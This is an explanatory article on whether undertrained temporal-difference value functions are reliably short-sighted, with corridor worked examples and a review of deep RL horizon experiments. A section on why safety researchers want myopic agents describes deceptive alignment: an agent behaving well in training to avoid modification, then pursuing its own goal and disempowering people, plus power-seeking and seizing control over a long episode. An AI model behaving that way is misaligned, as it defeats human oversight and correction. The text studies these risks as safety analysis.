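# Whether limited training compute reliably makes learned value functions short-sighted

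## What makes a learned value function short-sighted?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. It acts in an environment, such as a game, a warehouse or a computer desktop, and receives a numerical reward that depends on what happens. Many agents rely on a value function, which is a learned estimate of the total reward they can expect from their current situation onward. This estimate lets an agent pass up a small gain now for a larger one later. If the estimate leaves out distant rewards, the agent will ignore them.

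Short-sighted value functions interest AI safety researchers because many of the dangers they worry about involve a system that plans far ahead. One popular way of learning a value function passes information about a reward back by only one time step per update, so some researchers expect an agent trained with little compute to attend only to the near term, and therefore to be safer. Whether they are right depends partly on whether "short-sighted" describes the agent's training objective, its value estimates or its behaviour.

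### Rewards and discounting

Reinforcement learning divides time into steps. At each step the agent is in some state, such as a chess position or a location in a building. It picks an action, and the environment returns a reward and a new state. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy.

Suppose a robot is standing at a junction. If it turns left, it collects a coin worth 1 on its first step, and the episode (one run of the task from start to finish) ends. If it turns right, it passes through a corridor of three empty cells and collects a prize worth 10 on its fourth step, which also ends the episode.

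The agent tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of its future rewards. Most methods discount this sum by multiplying each reward by a discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay.

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here Gₜ is the return from step t onwards, and Rₜ₊₁ is the reward that follows the action taken at step t. With γ = 0.9, the right turn has a return of 10 × 0.9³, or 7.29, which is better than taking the coin. With γ = 0.4, its return is only 0.64, and the robot does better to take the coin. The better choice changes at a γ of about 0.46. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts.

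The discount horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of steps over which the objective takes reward into account, which is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. The number is approximate because discounting shrinks later rewards gradually instead of cutting them off. At γ = 0.5 the horizon is 2 steps, yet the robot should still turn right, since a prize of 10 halved three times is worth 1.25.

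A value function assigns an expected return to each state, or to each action in a state, in which case it is called a Q-function. For the robot with γ = 0.9, the correct values of the three corridor cells are 8.1, 9 and 10, and the correct values of the two turns at the junction are 7.29 for right and 1 for left. An agent acts greedily if it always takes the action with the highest value. Acting greedily isn't short-sighted when the values are correct. The value 7.29 already accounts for everything that will happen in the corridor, so the robot can choose by comparing two numbers, without looking past its next step. Because the robot's foresight comes entirely from these values, it matters a great deal how the agent learned them.

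### Learning the numbers

Suppose the robot's table starts out wrong, with every entry at zero. *Temporal-Difference Learning*, a chapter of a standard textbook, describes two ways to fill in the table from experience.

A Monte Carlo method waits until the episode is over, adds up the discounted rewards that actually followed each state, and moves its estimate for that state part of the way towards the total. Temporal-difference (TD) learning does not wait. In its simplest form, one-step TD, the learner makes this update after every single step:

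V(Sₜ) ← V(Sₜ) + α [Rₜ₊₁ + γV(Sₜ₊₁) − V(Sₜ)]

V(Sₜ) is the current estimate for the state the agent has just left, and the arrow means "replace with". Rₜ₊₁ is the reward just received, V(Sₜ₊₁) is the current estimate for the state just reached, and γ is the discount factor. The step size α (alpha), between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves. The bracket is the TD error, the gap between the old estimate and a slightly better informed one. The rule works because the correct value of a state equals the expected next reward plus γ times the expected correct value of the next state. Q-function learners apply the same rule to state-action pairs.

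Unlike Monte Carlo learning, TD learning updates one estimate towards another, which is called bootstrapping. Suppose the robot makes one trip down the corridor with γ = 0.9 and α = ½. When it leaves the junction, it receives no reward and reaches a cell whose estimate is zero, so the value of turning right stays at zero. The estimates for the first two cells stay at zero for the same reason. Only the estimate for the third cell, next to the prize, changes, rising from 0 to 5. A Monte Carlo learner on the same trip would move the value of turning right halfway to 7.29, to about 3.6, and would already rank it above the coin. The TD learner needs more trips before the prize affects its estimate at the junction. The argument that limited training compute makes agents short-sighted rests on this slow backward spread of value.

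The textbook's example is a drive home, in which the "reward" on each leg is the minutes it takes and there is no discounting. A commuter leaves the highway expecting 15 more minutes. Ten minutes later she is stuck behind a truck and expects another 10. The drive from the highway ends up taking 23. A Monte Carlo learner computes an error of 8 minutes in the highway estimate, but only once she is home. A TD learner computes an error of 5 while she is still behind the truck (10 minutes gone plus 10 expected, against 15), and later assigns the other 3 to the estimate she made there. In general, if the estimates stay fixed during an episode, the Monte Carlo error equals the discounted sum of the TD errors from that point on. But with TD, the last 3 minutes will affect the highway estimate only on a later drive.

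Bootstrapping is still useful, partly because the learner can use each step as it comes and partly because the later estimates may already be good. If the commuter moves to a new office but joins the highway at the same place, she has years of experience with the drive from there. A TD update uses that experience immediately to estimate the travel time from the new office, whereas a Monte Carlo update uses the times of whole drives, including any delays caused by trucks.

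Training compute here means how many times the learner can update its estimates during training, and how much experience and how large a network each update uses. It does not include the computation the agent uses later to choose actions.

### Objective, values, behaviour

Something is short-sighted, or myopic, if it gives little or no weight to distant consequences. An objective is short-sighted if its discount factor γ is small. Learned values are short-sighted if they do not yet reflect distant rewards, whatever the γ. An agent's behaviour is short-sighted if later consequences do not affect its choices. People often conflate these, but each can occur without the others.

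A robot trained with γ = 0 can still act with foresight if its rewards come from a supervisor who knows the building. If the supervisor immediately rewards it with 7.29 for turning right and 1 for turning left, its estimates come out at 7.29 and 1, the same as those of a fully trained robot with γ = 0.9 and no supervisor. With similar rewards in the other cells, it walks all the way to the prize. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah call this "foresight-via-reward" in a post on the deliberately short-sighted training method proposed in *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025). They contrast it with "foresight-via-optimization", where the training procedure itself credits an action with the rewards it later unlocks. They also point to imitation as a source of foresight. A language model that learns to predict only the next fragment of text can still write whole paragraphs, because it copies patterns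 that people produced by planning.

After its single trip, the TD learner has short-sighted values. Its γ is 0.9, so its objective extends well past the prize, but its table lists turning right at zero. If it also tries the left turn once, that entry rises from 0 to 0.5, and if it then acts greedily on its table, it will take the coin. If it instead has a floor plan and simulates four steps before it moves, it finds the 10 at the end of the corridor, compares that prize's discounted value of 7.29 with the coin's 1, and turns right. Its behaviour is then far-sighted, even though its table hasn't improved.

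The robot with the correct table would still act short-sightedly if it ignored the table and chose its actions by simulating two steps and adding up the rewards. It would find 1 on the left and nothing on the right, and take the coin. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes an agent that is deliberately short-sighted in much the same way. It plans only N steps ahead in a simulated world, although it keeps acting in the real one indefinitely.

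The robot picks up the coin in several of these cases, but continued training shows how they differ. A robot with γ = 0.4 will take the coin however long it trains, because taking the coin is optimal at that γ. The undertrained robot with γ = 0.9 takes the coin by mistake, and more training corrects it.

### Why anyone would want a short-sighted agent

Deceptive alignment, the behaviour that many safety researchers fear most, requires long-term planning. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, defines it as a case in which an AI system pursues a long-horizon goal that people do not want, knows that they do not want it, and deliberately disempowers them to achieve it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) illustrates how this could survive training. An agent that plans over a long horizon takes the approved action during training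 to avoid being modified, then switches to the action that serves its own goal. An agent indifferent to everything after the current episode would gain nothing by doing this, and would have little reason to gather money, access or influence for later use. According to *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), longer horizons leave more time to acquire and use power, and they make it easier to justify a temporary sacrifice such as pretending to be well-behaved. Short horizons also help designers, because a reward function that is wrong about the far future does no immediate damage if the agent never plans past a fixed number of steps.

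It is less clear how much protection this provides. The same discussion in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* warns that a very capable system could do a lot of harm in a short time, and that people will want machines to do long-term jobs such as running factories, companies and scientific experiments. The length of an episode can also depend on how the AI interprets it. Redwood Research's January 2026 essay *Fitness-Seekers* considers AI systems whose goal is to score well on the current episode. A system that expects its reward after a single small task probably has no time to seize power first, but one that treats its entire deployment as a single episode might find that seizing power is a good way to score well.

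Myopic training need not produce myopic reasoning. Training is myopic when it credits an action only with near rewards, and reasoning is myopic when the agent ignores later consequences in deciding what to do. Suppose the robot's supervisor rewards each move according to where it leads. In a harder building than this one, the robot that gets the most reward will be the one that can work out where moves lead, so training with γ = 0 will have selected for long-range planning.

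Selection can also come from outside the reward. *Non-myopia stories* gives an example with 100 stamp-collecting agents. Every 10 days, gradient descent, the standard method for adjusting a network's weights, updates each agent based on the stamps it has just collected. Every 50 days, an outer loop copies the weights of the best 50 agents over those of the worst 50. The inner updates favour collecting stamps soon, but the outer loop favours the agents that do best over the full 50 days. In experiments, Krueger and colleagues found that adding this kind of outer loop sometimes produces far-sighted behaviour.

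An agent that cares only about the present might still behave patiently. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes a button that gives +1 in this episode and −10 in the next. An agent concerned only with the current episode should press it. But if the agent believes that its predecessor reasoned exactly as it does, it expects to end up with −9 if it presses, because its predecessor will have pressed too, and 0 if it doesn't. Uncertainty about the date can have a similar effect. If a press instead takes 10 points from every agent after step 1,000, an agent that sees more than a 10% chance of being one of them does better not to press. *Open Problems with Myopia* argues that myopic training is not enough to produce myopic reasoning, and concedes that it is unclear precisely what myopic reasoning is.

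## Why would too little training leave a value function short-sighted?

More trips down the corridor would have corrected the undertrained robot's table. Whether limited compute makes agents short-sighted depends on how many more trips it would take and how fast that number grows with the corridor's length. Both can be calculated exactly for simple learners.

### Each round adds one step

The cleanest case is value iteration, a method for environments whose rules the learner already knows. The learner does not have to explore, and chance cannot mislead it. It keeps an estimate for every state and, in each round, replaces all of them at once:

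Vₖ₊₁(s) = maxₐ [r(s, a) + γVₖ(s′)]

Here r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, s′ is the state that follows, and maxₐ picks the action that makes the bracket largest. (Where chance decides the next state, the learner averages over the possibilities.)

If every estimate starts at zero, then after one round V₁(s) is the largest reward available on the next step. For each possible next reward, the second round adds γ times the largest reward available on the step after it, then keeps the best total, so V₂(s) is the best discounted return that two steps can yield. Each further round extends the plan by one step. After k rounds, every estimate equals the discounted return of the best k-step plan, and a reward or penalty more than k steps away has no effect on it, however large.

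Control theorists have long known this. *Value iteration with stopping criterion* (Granzotto, Postoyan and colleagues, 2026) restates it in a more general form, in which round i solves a planning problem that ends after i steps and the starting estimates supply the value of the final state. *Stabilizing Value Iteration with and without Approximation Errors* (2014) calls the estimates from an unfinished run "immature". *CertRL* (2020), which formalises the theory in the proof-checking language Coq, equates value iteration with the step-by-step calculation of the best n-step returns.

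An agent that runs k rounds and then takes the action that scored highest in the last round behaves exactly as if it planned k steps ahead before each move. The planner in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* is deliberately short-sighted in this way, but here the same behaviour comes from stopping the computation early.

The number of rounds needed depends on γ. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that after k rounds the largest error in the table is at most γᵏ times the largest initial error, however many states there are. At γ = 0.9, 44 rounds bring the error below 1% of its original size. At γ = 0.999, the bound guarantees this only after about 4,600 rounds, and some environments do take that long. For example, a machine that pays 1 on every step forever is worth 1,000 at γ = 0.999, but an estimate that starts at zero reaches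 about 95 after 100 rounds, which is the discounted value of the next hundred payments.

### A corridor with one reward

Most agents don't know the rules in advance and have to learn from experience, moving each estimate only part of the way towards its target. Suppose an agent learns in a long corridor with a reward of 1 at the far end and no other rewards. Cell d is d steps from the reward, so leaving cell 1 gives the reward, while leaving cell 2 gives nothing and leads to cell 1. Every estimate starts at zero. In each episode, the agent walks the whole corridor and applies the one-step TD update to each cell as it leaves, so one episode is one sweep.

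The update for cell d, rearranged slightly from the form in the previous section, is

V(d) ← (1 − α)V(d) + αγV(d − 1)

and for cell 1 the target is simply the reward, so V(1) ← (1 − α)V(1) + α. The agent passes cell d before it reaches cell d − 1, so the V(d − 1) on the right is left over from the previous sweep.

The correct value of cell d is γ^(d−1). Let F(d, k) be the share of that value that the cell has acquired after k sweeps. Dividing the update by γ^(d−1) removes γ from the equation:

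F(d, k + 1) = (1 − α)F(d, k) + αF(d − 1, k)

F(0, k) stands for the reward and is always 1, while F(d, 0) is 0 for every cell.

Coin tosses follow the same rule. Take a coin that lands heads with probability α, and consider the chance of at least d heads in k + 1 tosses. If the last toss is tails, which happens with probability 1 − α, the first k tosses must have produced all d heads. If it is heads, d − 1 from the first k are enough. That is the equation for F, and the starting conditions match too, since zero or more heads is a certainty and no tosses give no heads. The two quantities are therefore equal:

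V(d) after k sweeps = γ^(d−1) × P(Binomial(k, α) ≥ d)

Binomial(k, α) is the number of heads in k tosses.

For the robot's right turn, d = 4, the prize is 10, γ = 0.9 and α = ½. After four trips, the formula gives a value of 7.29 × 1/16, or 0.46, which is below the coin's estimated value of 0.5 after a single try. After five trips, it gives 7.29 × 6/32, or 1.37, which exceeds the coin's full value of 1. The robot needs five trips to learn that the right turn is better, which a Monte Carlo learner learned in one.

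The pattern is clearer in longer corridors. The table below uses α = 0.1, γ = 0.999 and 1,000 sweeps. For comparison, the last column gives the correct values for γ = 0.99, which has a discount horizon of 100 steps.

| Distance from reward | Correct value | Share learned | Learned value | Correct value at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.924 | 98.7% | 0.912 | 0.452 |
| 100 | 0.906 | 51.5% | 0.467 | 0.370 |
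| 120 | 0.888 | 2.2% | 0.020 | 0.302 |

The correct value hardly changes between cell 80 and cell 120, but the learned value falls from almost right to almost zero. The number of heads in 1,000 tosses is usually close to 100 (its standard deviation is about 9.5), so cells much closer to the reward than cell 100 have nearly all of their value, and cells much farther away have almost none. After k sweeps the boundary lies αk cells from the reward, so here it moves one cell every ten sweeps. The blurred zone around it grows only with the square root of k, so the boundary gets sharper relative to its distance from the reward. After 100,000 sweeps, the boundary is 10,000 cells out and the standard deviation is about 95.

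Undertraining and discounting therefore limit an agent differently, even when both give a horizon of about 100 steps. At cell 120, discounting with γ = 0.99 still leaves 30% of the reward, while training with too few sweeps leaves 2%, and almost nothing a little farther out.

A trace of the reward runs ahead of the boundary. It reaches cell d on sweep d, but its size is only γ^(d−1)α^d, which is around 10⁻¹⁰⁰ for cell 100. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proves the undiscounted version of this and concludes that the number of updates TD learning needs grows exponentially with the delay. That conclusion doesn't follow in the corridor, where later sweeps add far more than the first trace and cell 100 is half right after 1,000 sweeps. The paper's measurements also point to slower growth. On an artificial task with a delayed reward, Q-learning needed about 66,000 episodes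 when the delay was 10 steps and about 467,000 when it was 40. A fourfold delay took seven times the training, which is more than proportional but far from exponential.

The number of sweeps needed does grow exponentially with distance if the step size shrinks in a common way, with α set to 1/n on the nth update, which makes the estimate a plain average of all its targets. *Notes on Q-Learning Scalability* gives a nearly identical rule as a standard way to meet the conditions that guarantee Q-learning converges. In the coin version, the nth toss now lands heads with probability 1/n, so the expected number of heads after k tosses is 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/k, or roughly ln k + 0.58. After 1,000 sweeps the boundary has moved only about 7.5 cells, and reaching cell 100 would take something like 10⁴³ sweeps.

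### The learned horizon

The learned horizon, the distance over which the learned values reflect reward, is roughly the smaller of two distances. The first is the discount horizon, about 1/(1 − γ) steps, beyond which the objective gives rewards little weight. The second is αk steps, the distance training has passed value back. In the table, the discount horizon is 1,000 steps and value has travelled 100, so the shortage of training sets the limit. At γ = 0.9, with the same 1,000 sweeps, the discount horizon is 10 steps. The boundary still lies near cell 100, but the correct value there is only 0.00003, so more training would change almost nothing.

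The case for safety through undertraining is easiest to make when γ is close to 1. Suppose a developer trains an agent with γ = 0.999 or higher but has compute for only 1,000 sweeps. Deceptive alignment brings a reward only after people have stopped checking. If that reward lies 10,000 steps away, it contributes nothing to the agent's values, because each sweep carries reward information back at most one step. An agent that acts greedily on those values has no reason to make even a small sacrifice for it. The developer is also unlikely to train for long enough by accident, because a corridor ten times longer needs ten times as many sweeps, each with ten times as many updates, or a hundred times as many updates in total.

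Routine step penalties can push the agent's value estimates further in the same direction. *Recursive Backwards Q-Learning in Deterministic Environments* (2024) points out that when every step carries a penalty of 1, the estimates along the best path get worse before they get better. The penalties lower the estimates immediately, but the reward at the end takes several episodes to affect the earlier steps, even if the agent follows the best path every time. Until then, the best path looks worse than untried actions.

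The corridor also has no randomness. Random transitions can make learning much slower for reasons unrelated to distance. Chen and colleagues describe a four-state environment in which Q-learning, started from zero, needs on the order of 1/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) rounds of updates to reduce its typical error to ε.

The pattern also appears in neural networks. In *On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning*, Li (2026) proves that, for networks trained by TD on a constructed family of tasks lasting H steps, a number of updates proportional to H times the dimension of the problem is enough to learn values that an agent can act on. This is an upper bound, so it does not rule out faster learning, but it grows with H in the same way as in the corridor. Li also shows that an early stage with no reward of its own can begin to learn from a later stage whose estimate is still imperfect, as the cells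 of the corridor do.

### What the argument assumes

The corridor formula is exact only because the example satisfies five premises. The conclusion applies to an agent only if the agent also satisfies them, at least approximately.

1. Each target looks one step ahead, at an estimate that an earlier sweep left behind.
2. The starting values contain no information about distant rewards.
3. Updating one state does not inform distant ones.
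4. The agent acts on its values without searching ahead.
5. Training stops.

The argument depends on one-step targets. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that with these targets, a reward directly changes only the value of the state and action that led to it. Targets that sum several rewards before bootstrapping pass value back several steps at a time. In the corridor, a Monte Carlo learner with α = 0.1 brings every cell to 99.5% of its correct value after 50 sweeps, whatever the cell's distance from the reward.

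The order of the updates also matters. If the agent replays each walk from end to beginning, every cell learns from a neighbour that has just changed. *Sample-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Episodic Backward Update* (2018) gives an example with four states in a row and one reward, where updating backwards finds the best policy after only five updates. The method uses a step size of 1 within the episode, which accounts for nearly all of the gain in the corridor. A backward sweep with step size α moves the boundary α/(1 − α) cells on average. At α = 0.1 that is 0.11 cells instead of 0.1, while at α = 1 a single sweep carries the reward the whole length of the corridor.

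The textbook case sets all starting values to zero, which makes their influence easy to overlook. In a general result that Granzotto and colleagues restate, the estimate for a state after k rounds is the return of the best k-step plan, plus γᵏ times the starting estimate of the state where that plan ends. At γ = 0.999, γᵏ is still 0.37 after 1,000 rounds, so starting values influence the result for a long time in the regime where undertraining is supposed to produce short-sightedness. If they come from earlier training on a similar task, they can supply long-range information that the new training doesn't have to learn. Granzotto and colleagues allow non-zero starting values partly because these may speed up convergence.

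*ReversedQ* (2026) tested backward updates and better-informed starting values on a task built to be hard for ordinary Q-learning. The agent must get through one of two combination locks. At each step, only one action makes progress and any other leads to a dead end. The reward comes only at the end, 0.25 for one lock and 1 for the other. Each technique raised the reward above that of the baseline algorithm, RandomizedQ, and the full method also needed fewer episodes.

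Tables satisfy the third premise automatically, because each update changes only one entry. Neural networks do not, because they use the same weights to produce the estimates for every state. *Notes on Q-Learning Scalability* explains that changing the weights to correct one estimate also changes others. This could spread information about a reward to distant states without a chain of updates, or it could spread mistakes.

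Searching ahead at decision time lengthens the horizon. With exact value iteration, an agent that simulates m steps and scores the end points with k-round values chooses by the best return over k + m steps. The robot with the floor plan searched ahead with a blank table (k = 0) and still found the prize. The boundary also keeps moving if training continues. Another 1,000 sweeps would shift it to cell 200 and raise the value of cell 120 from 0.02 to 0.888.

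The example makes learning easier by having the agent walk the whole corridor every time. A robot that chose its own actions greedily from its table would take the coin and end the episode. It would then gather no more experience of the corridor, so its estimate for the right turn would stop changing. Agents usually take some random actions during training to avoid this, but getting through a long corridor that way takes many lucky ones in a row. Poor exploration could therefore keep values short-sighted well beyond the point that the formula predicts.

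### What would make the limit reliable

An undertrained agent may well be short-sighted, but that possibility is not enough to rely on for safety. Three tests cover most of what else is needed.

People need to be able to calculate, before deployment, roughly how many steps ahead the agent's values reach. In the corridor this takes one multiplication if the step size is fixed and known. If they know only that the agent had 1,000 sweeps, the boundary could be at cell 7 (with a step size of 1/n), cell 100 (at α = 0.1) or cell 1,000 (at α = 1). Underestimating the reach is the dangerous error, because it leads people to trust an agent whose values reach further than they think.

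The limit also has to hold across algorithms and starting weights. If two developers use the same amount of compute and one gets a horizon a hundred times longer because of a different update order or a pretrained network, the limit applies only to a particular training method. We could then infer little from a compute cap about how far ahead the resulting agent looks. This test matters most to regulators and others who can see a training budget but not the details of the training run.

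Finally, the limit on training has to last after deployment for the agent to stay short-sighted. Owners often keep training a system that works, or give it tools that let it search ahead. More of the same training removes an undertrained agent's short-sightedness, even if nobody decides to make it more far-sighted.

No one appears to have defended the narrow claim that a small training budget reliably keeps an agent's values short-sighted and that this makes the agent safer. The claim's two halves come from separate groups of researchers. Reinforcement learning researchers describe the slow spread of value as a nuisance and propose ways around it. For example, *A reinforcement learning approach to rare trajectory sampling* (2020) warns that it takes at least n trajectories, and probably many more, for a reward to inform a transition n steps earlier, and recommends averaging over targets of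 different lengths to speed this up.

Safety researchers who write about myopia usually mean a way of reasoning, which a fully trained agent could have as easily as an undertrained one. Even that may not rule out deceptive alignment. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes several ways in which limiting how far ahead an agent cares fails to do so.

Seohong Park probably comes closest to the argument from scarce compute in his essay *Q-learning is not yet scalable*, where he argues that one-step TD methods do badly on tasks of more than about 100 meaningful decisions. But he attributes this to errors that build up as one estimate learns from another, and he doubts that more data and larger models can easily remove them. An agent limited by such errors would stay limited as its training budget grew, whereas if scarce compute were the cause, a larger budget would fix the problem.

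## Do deep networks show the limit, and do longer backups remove it?

The corridor formula describes a table, in which each update changes one entry exactly as intended. Most current agents store their values in a neural network, which may fit its targets slightly badly, and bootstrapping then passes the error to states further back. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) measures how well networks perform as tasks get longer, first on a toy problem and then on simulated robots.

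### The combination lock

The toy problem is a combination lock with H states in a row. In each state, one of two actions moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. The correct actions and the order of the states are random, so the agent has to memorise the correct action for each of the H states. Each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the end, and there is no discounting (γ = 1). The correct value of a state is therefore minus the number of steps left.

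Park and colleagues trained two deep Q-networks (DQN), neural networks that learn by Q-learning. One used one-step targets, and the other used 64-step targets, which pass value back 64 states at a time. Both learned from fixed datasets that covered the lock evenly, so poor exploration could not limit either one. Each trained for 5 million gradient steps (adjustments to the network's weights) on locks with 256 to 4,096 states.

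As the locks got longer, the one-step learner's success rate dropped faster. The two learners had similar TD errors, meaning their estimates were about equally close to their training targets. But the one-step learner had much larger Q errors, the gaps between its estimates and the correct values, and these errors grew with distance from the end of the lock. Larger networks, lower learning rates and slower-moving targets helped little or not at all.

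In most real tasks nobody knows the correct values, so developers can measure the TD error but not the Q error. A developer who watched only the TD error would have thought the two networks were about equally well trained.

### Slow spread and accumulated error

A one-step learner can end up with bad values for distant states in two ways. The first is the slow spread of value described in the previous section, which more training fixes.

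The second is accumulated error, often called bias accumulation. If each target is a little wrong, a state's estimate inherits the errors of all the states after it. *Notes on Q-Learning Scalability* gives the total over D steps as roughly ε₀ + γε₁ + γ²ε₂ + … + γ^(D−1)ε_(D−1), where each ε is the error that one step adds. More updates don't necessarily help, because each round can add new errors.

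Accumulated error doesn't make an agent short-sighted. Suppose the robot from the earlier example can take a coin worth 1 or enter a corridor of 20 cells with nothing at the end. If γ = 0.999 and its network overstates every target by 0.1, the errors add up to 1.98 at the corridor's entrance, so the robot gives up the coin and enters the empty corridor. Negative errors would make it ignore a real prize. Errors of mixed sign partly cancel, but Q-learning builds each target from the highest of several estimates, which favours estimates that are too high.

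Undertraining could therefore leave an agent with values that are wrong in either direction. For safety, that is worse than short-sightedness, because nobody can predict which distant outcomes the agent will pursue.

The errors measured on the lock don't show which mechanism caused them. An unfinished one-step learner would also make its largest Q errors far from the goal, because value reaches those states last. It could also have a small TD error, because deep Q-learners usually compute their targets with a slowly updated copy of the network (the target network), and an estimate can match an outdated target.

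During training, the target network moved 0.5% of the way towards the current network at every gradient step. If the current network always fitted its targets perfectly, the target network would follow the corridor formula with α = 0.005. After 5 million steps, the boundary would lie 25,000 states from the goal, six times the length of the longest lock. Real networks fit their targets more slowly, but the margin suggests that the one-step learner did not simply run out of updates. Accumulated error is the likelier cause, and Park and colleagues give the same explanation.

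The success rates probably overstate the advantage of 64-step targets. Each segment in the 64-step learner's data contained either 64 right actions or 64 wrong ones. A wrong action in the first state lowers the true return by 1, because the agent stays where it is, but it lowers the 64-step target by 64, because the data continue with 63 more mistakes. In the first state of the longest lock, the one-step learner therefore has to detect a difference of 1 between two values of about −4,100, while the 64-step learner has to detect a difference of 64. The Q errors are better evidence, since they compare the estimates with the true distance to the goal.

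### Robots and a billion examples

The four robot tasks come from OGBench, a public collection of simulated problems. In one, a humanoid robot walks through a giant maze. In two others, a robot arm solves the "Lights Out" puzzle by pressing buttons, with 20 buttons in one task and 24 in the other. In the last, the arm rearranges eight cubes. The learners train only on recordings of robots that wander the maze, press random buttons or move random cubes. They are then tested on goals that the recordings did not aim for.

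Park and colleagues generated up to a billion recorded steps per task, a thousand times as many as usual, and set γ at 0.999. None of the four standard methods they tested solved every task, and success rates often levelled off far below 100% as the data grew. The same methods generally did well on tasks with only two cubes or 16 buttons, so neither the code nor the style of the recordings caused the failures.

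They then tried to improve one of these methods, SAC+BC, which learns from one-step targets while keeping the agent's actions close to the recorded ones. A network 35 times larger, with 591 million parameters and eight days of training, did better on some tasks but mastered none of them. Transformers, larger batches, ensembles of ten value networks and several other changes did not solve the problem either.

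Longer targets helped much more. The table compares the success rates of SAC+BC with one-step targets, SAC+BC with 50-step targets (25 for the puzzles), and SHARSA, after 1 million or 5 million gradient steps on 100 million recorded steps.

| Task | One-step, 1M | One-step, 5M | Longer targets, 1M | Longer targets, 5M | SHARSA, 5M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid maze | 7% | 36% | 82% | 91% | 53% |
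| Puzzle, 20 buttons | 19% | 19% | 19% | 71% | 96% |
| Puzzle, 24 buttons | 13% | 14% | 3% | 21% | 64% |
| Eight cubes | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 36% |

A 50-step target spreads value faster and also gives errors fewer chances to build up, so the success of longer targets does not show whether slow spread or accumulated error limited the one-step learner. Extra training is a better test, since it should fix slow spread but not necessarily accumulated error.

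In the maze, the one-step learner improved from 7% to 36% with five times the training. In a separate test on a billion recorded steps, it improved again when training continued to 25 million gradient steps. Both gains are what we would expect from slow spread. On the puzzles, extra training made almost no difference to the one-step learner, but it raised the learner with longer targets from 19% to 71% on the smaller puzzle. Training for 25 million steps brought no significant improvement on the puzzles or the cubes. The evidence therefore favours accumulated error, with the maze as a partial exception. Success rates are only indirect evidence, because we can't tell from them whether a learner failed with values that were too high, too low or stuck near their starting point.

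On the cube task, longer targets left the success rate at zero, but a two-level imitation method with no value function reached 26%, so an agent can fail at a long task for reasons unrelated to its value function. Even with perfect values, a network has to learn which action suits each combination of state and goal, and this gets harder as goals get farther away. SHARSA addresses both this problem and the difficulty of learning values over long tasks. One network proposes 32 intermediate goals, 25 or 50 steps ahead, and a value function trained on longer targets picks the best. Another network, trained to imitate the recordings, then chooses the actions to reach it.

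The maze results also show that a table's limit applies only loosely to networks. Training for 5 million gradient steps on batches of 1,024 goes through a billion recorded steps about five times. In a table, five passes with one-step targets would carry value back five steps. The one-step network still succeeded in 32% to 44% of its attempts on four of the maze's five test goals, in a task that allows thousands of steps. A network's updates change the values of many states at once, which the corridor formula does not allow for.

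### Longer targets in the corridor

Longer targets are easier to analyse in the corridor, where fitting errors play no part. With n-step targets, a cell learns directly from the reward if it lies within n steps of it. Otherwise it learns from the cell n steps ahead. The coin-toss argument from the previous section still works, except that a cell now needs one head for every n steps of distance:

V(d) after k sweeps = γ^(d−1) × P(Binomial(k, α) ≥ ⌈d/n⌉)

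The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean "round up". The boundary now lies nαk cells from the reward. With α = 0.1 and 1,000 sweeps, 10-step targets move it from cell 100 to cell 1,000.

The table shows how many sweeps it takes to carry a reward back 1,000 steps when nothing is random and the step size is 1. Smaller step sizes slow every method down.

| Target | Sweeps or rounds | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| One-step | 1,000 | Errors can build up over 1,000 updates |
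| 10-step | 100 | Bias from poor actions in the data |
| Monte Carlo | 1 | Noisy targets, tied to past behaviour |
| Divide-and-conquer | 10 | Needs goal-reaching tasks and predictable outcomes |

Using n-step targets introduces off-policy bias when the data come from a different policy than the one the agent is learning. The value estimate for the first action then reflects everything the recorded agent did over the next n steps. This happened to help on the lock, because it further lowered the estimates for actions that were already wrong. In general, though, a good first action followed by nine poor ones will look bad. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their longer targets assume nearly optimal behaviour within short segments of the data. Longer segments spread value faster but make this assumption less plausible, so developers have to tune n for each task. Any fixed n also speeds up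 this spread only by a constant factor, so a corridor ten times longer still needs ten times as many sweeps.

Monte Carlo targets are fast but noisy. If every reward carries independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the undiscounted sum of 1,000 rewards has a standard deviation of about 32, so a learner needs about a thousand times as many samples to estimate that sum as accurately as a single reward. Monte Carlo targets also measure how well the recorded behaviour did, which may be far from the best the agent could do. If one recorded trip covers the first half of a route and another covers the second half, bootstrapping can combine them, but no single return covers the whole route.

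These drawbacks often matter little for a safety argument based on undertraining, because Monte Carlo targets don't have to be accurate to make an agent far-sighted. A noisy estimate of a reward 1,000 steps away may be enough to influence its choices. Similarly, rewarding a language model for the outcome of a whole task credits early steps without passing value back through a chain of estimates.

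### Doubling the distance each round

Divide-and-conquer learning avoids most of the noise and still needs few rounds. It applies to goal-reaching tasks, in which the agent earns a single reward of 1 on arriving at a chosen state. If actions always have the same effect, the correct value of state s for goal g is γ^d, where d is the smallest number of steps between them. For any state w on a shortest route,

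V(s, g) = V(s, w) × V(w, g)

A goal 1,000 steps away at γ = 0.999 has a value of 0.368. If the agent knows that each half of the route is worth 0.606, it can multiply the two values to get 0.368. The learner starts with the values of single steps. One round of combining gives it the values for every distance up to 2, the next for every distance up to 4, and the tenth for every distance up to 1,024. In the previous section's example, a reward 10,000 steps away was out of range after 1,000 sweeps. Divide-and-conquer would cover that distance in 14 rounds.

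A round can take more work than a sweep, because the learner must compute a value for every pair of states instead of one per state. But to value a single 1,000-step route, it can keep splitting the route in half until only single steps remain. This produces 1,999 segments in all, compared with the million updates a one-step learner performs in 1,000 sweeps of 1,000 cells.

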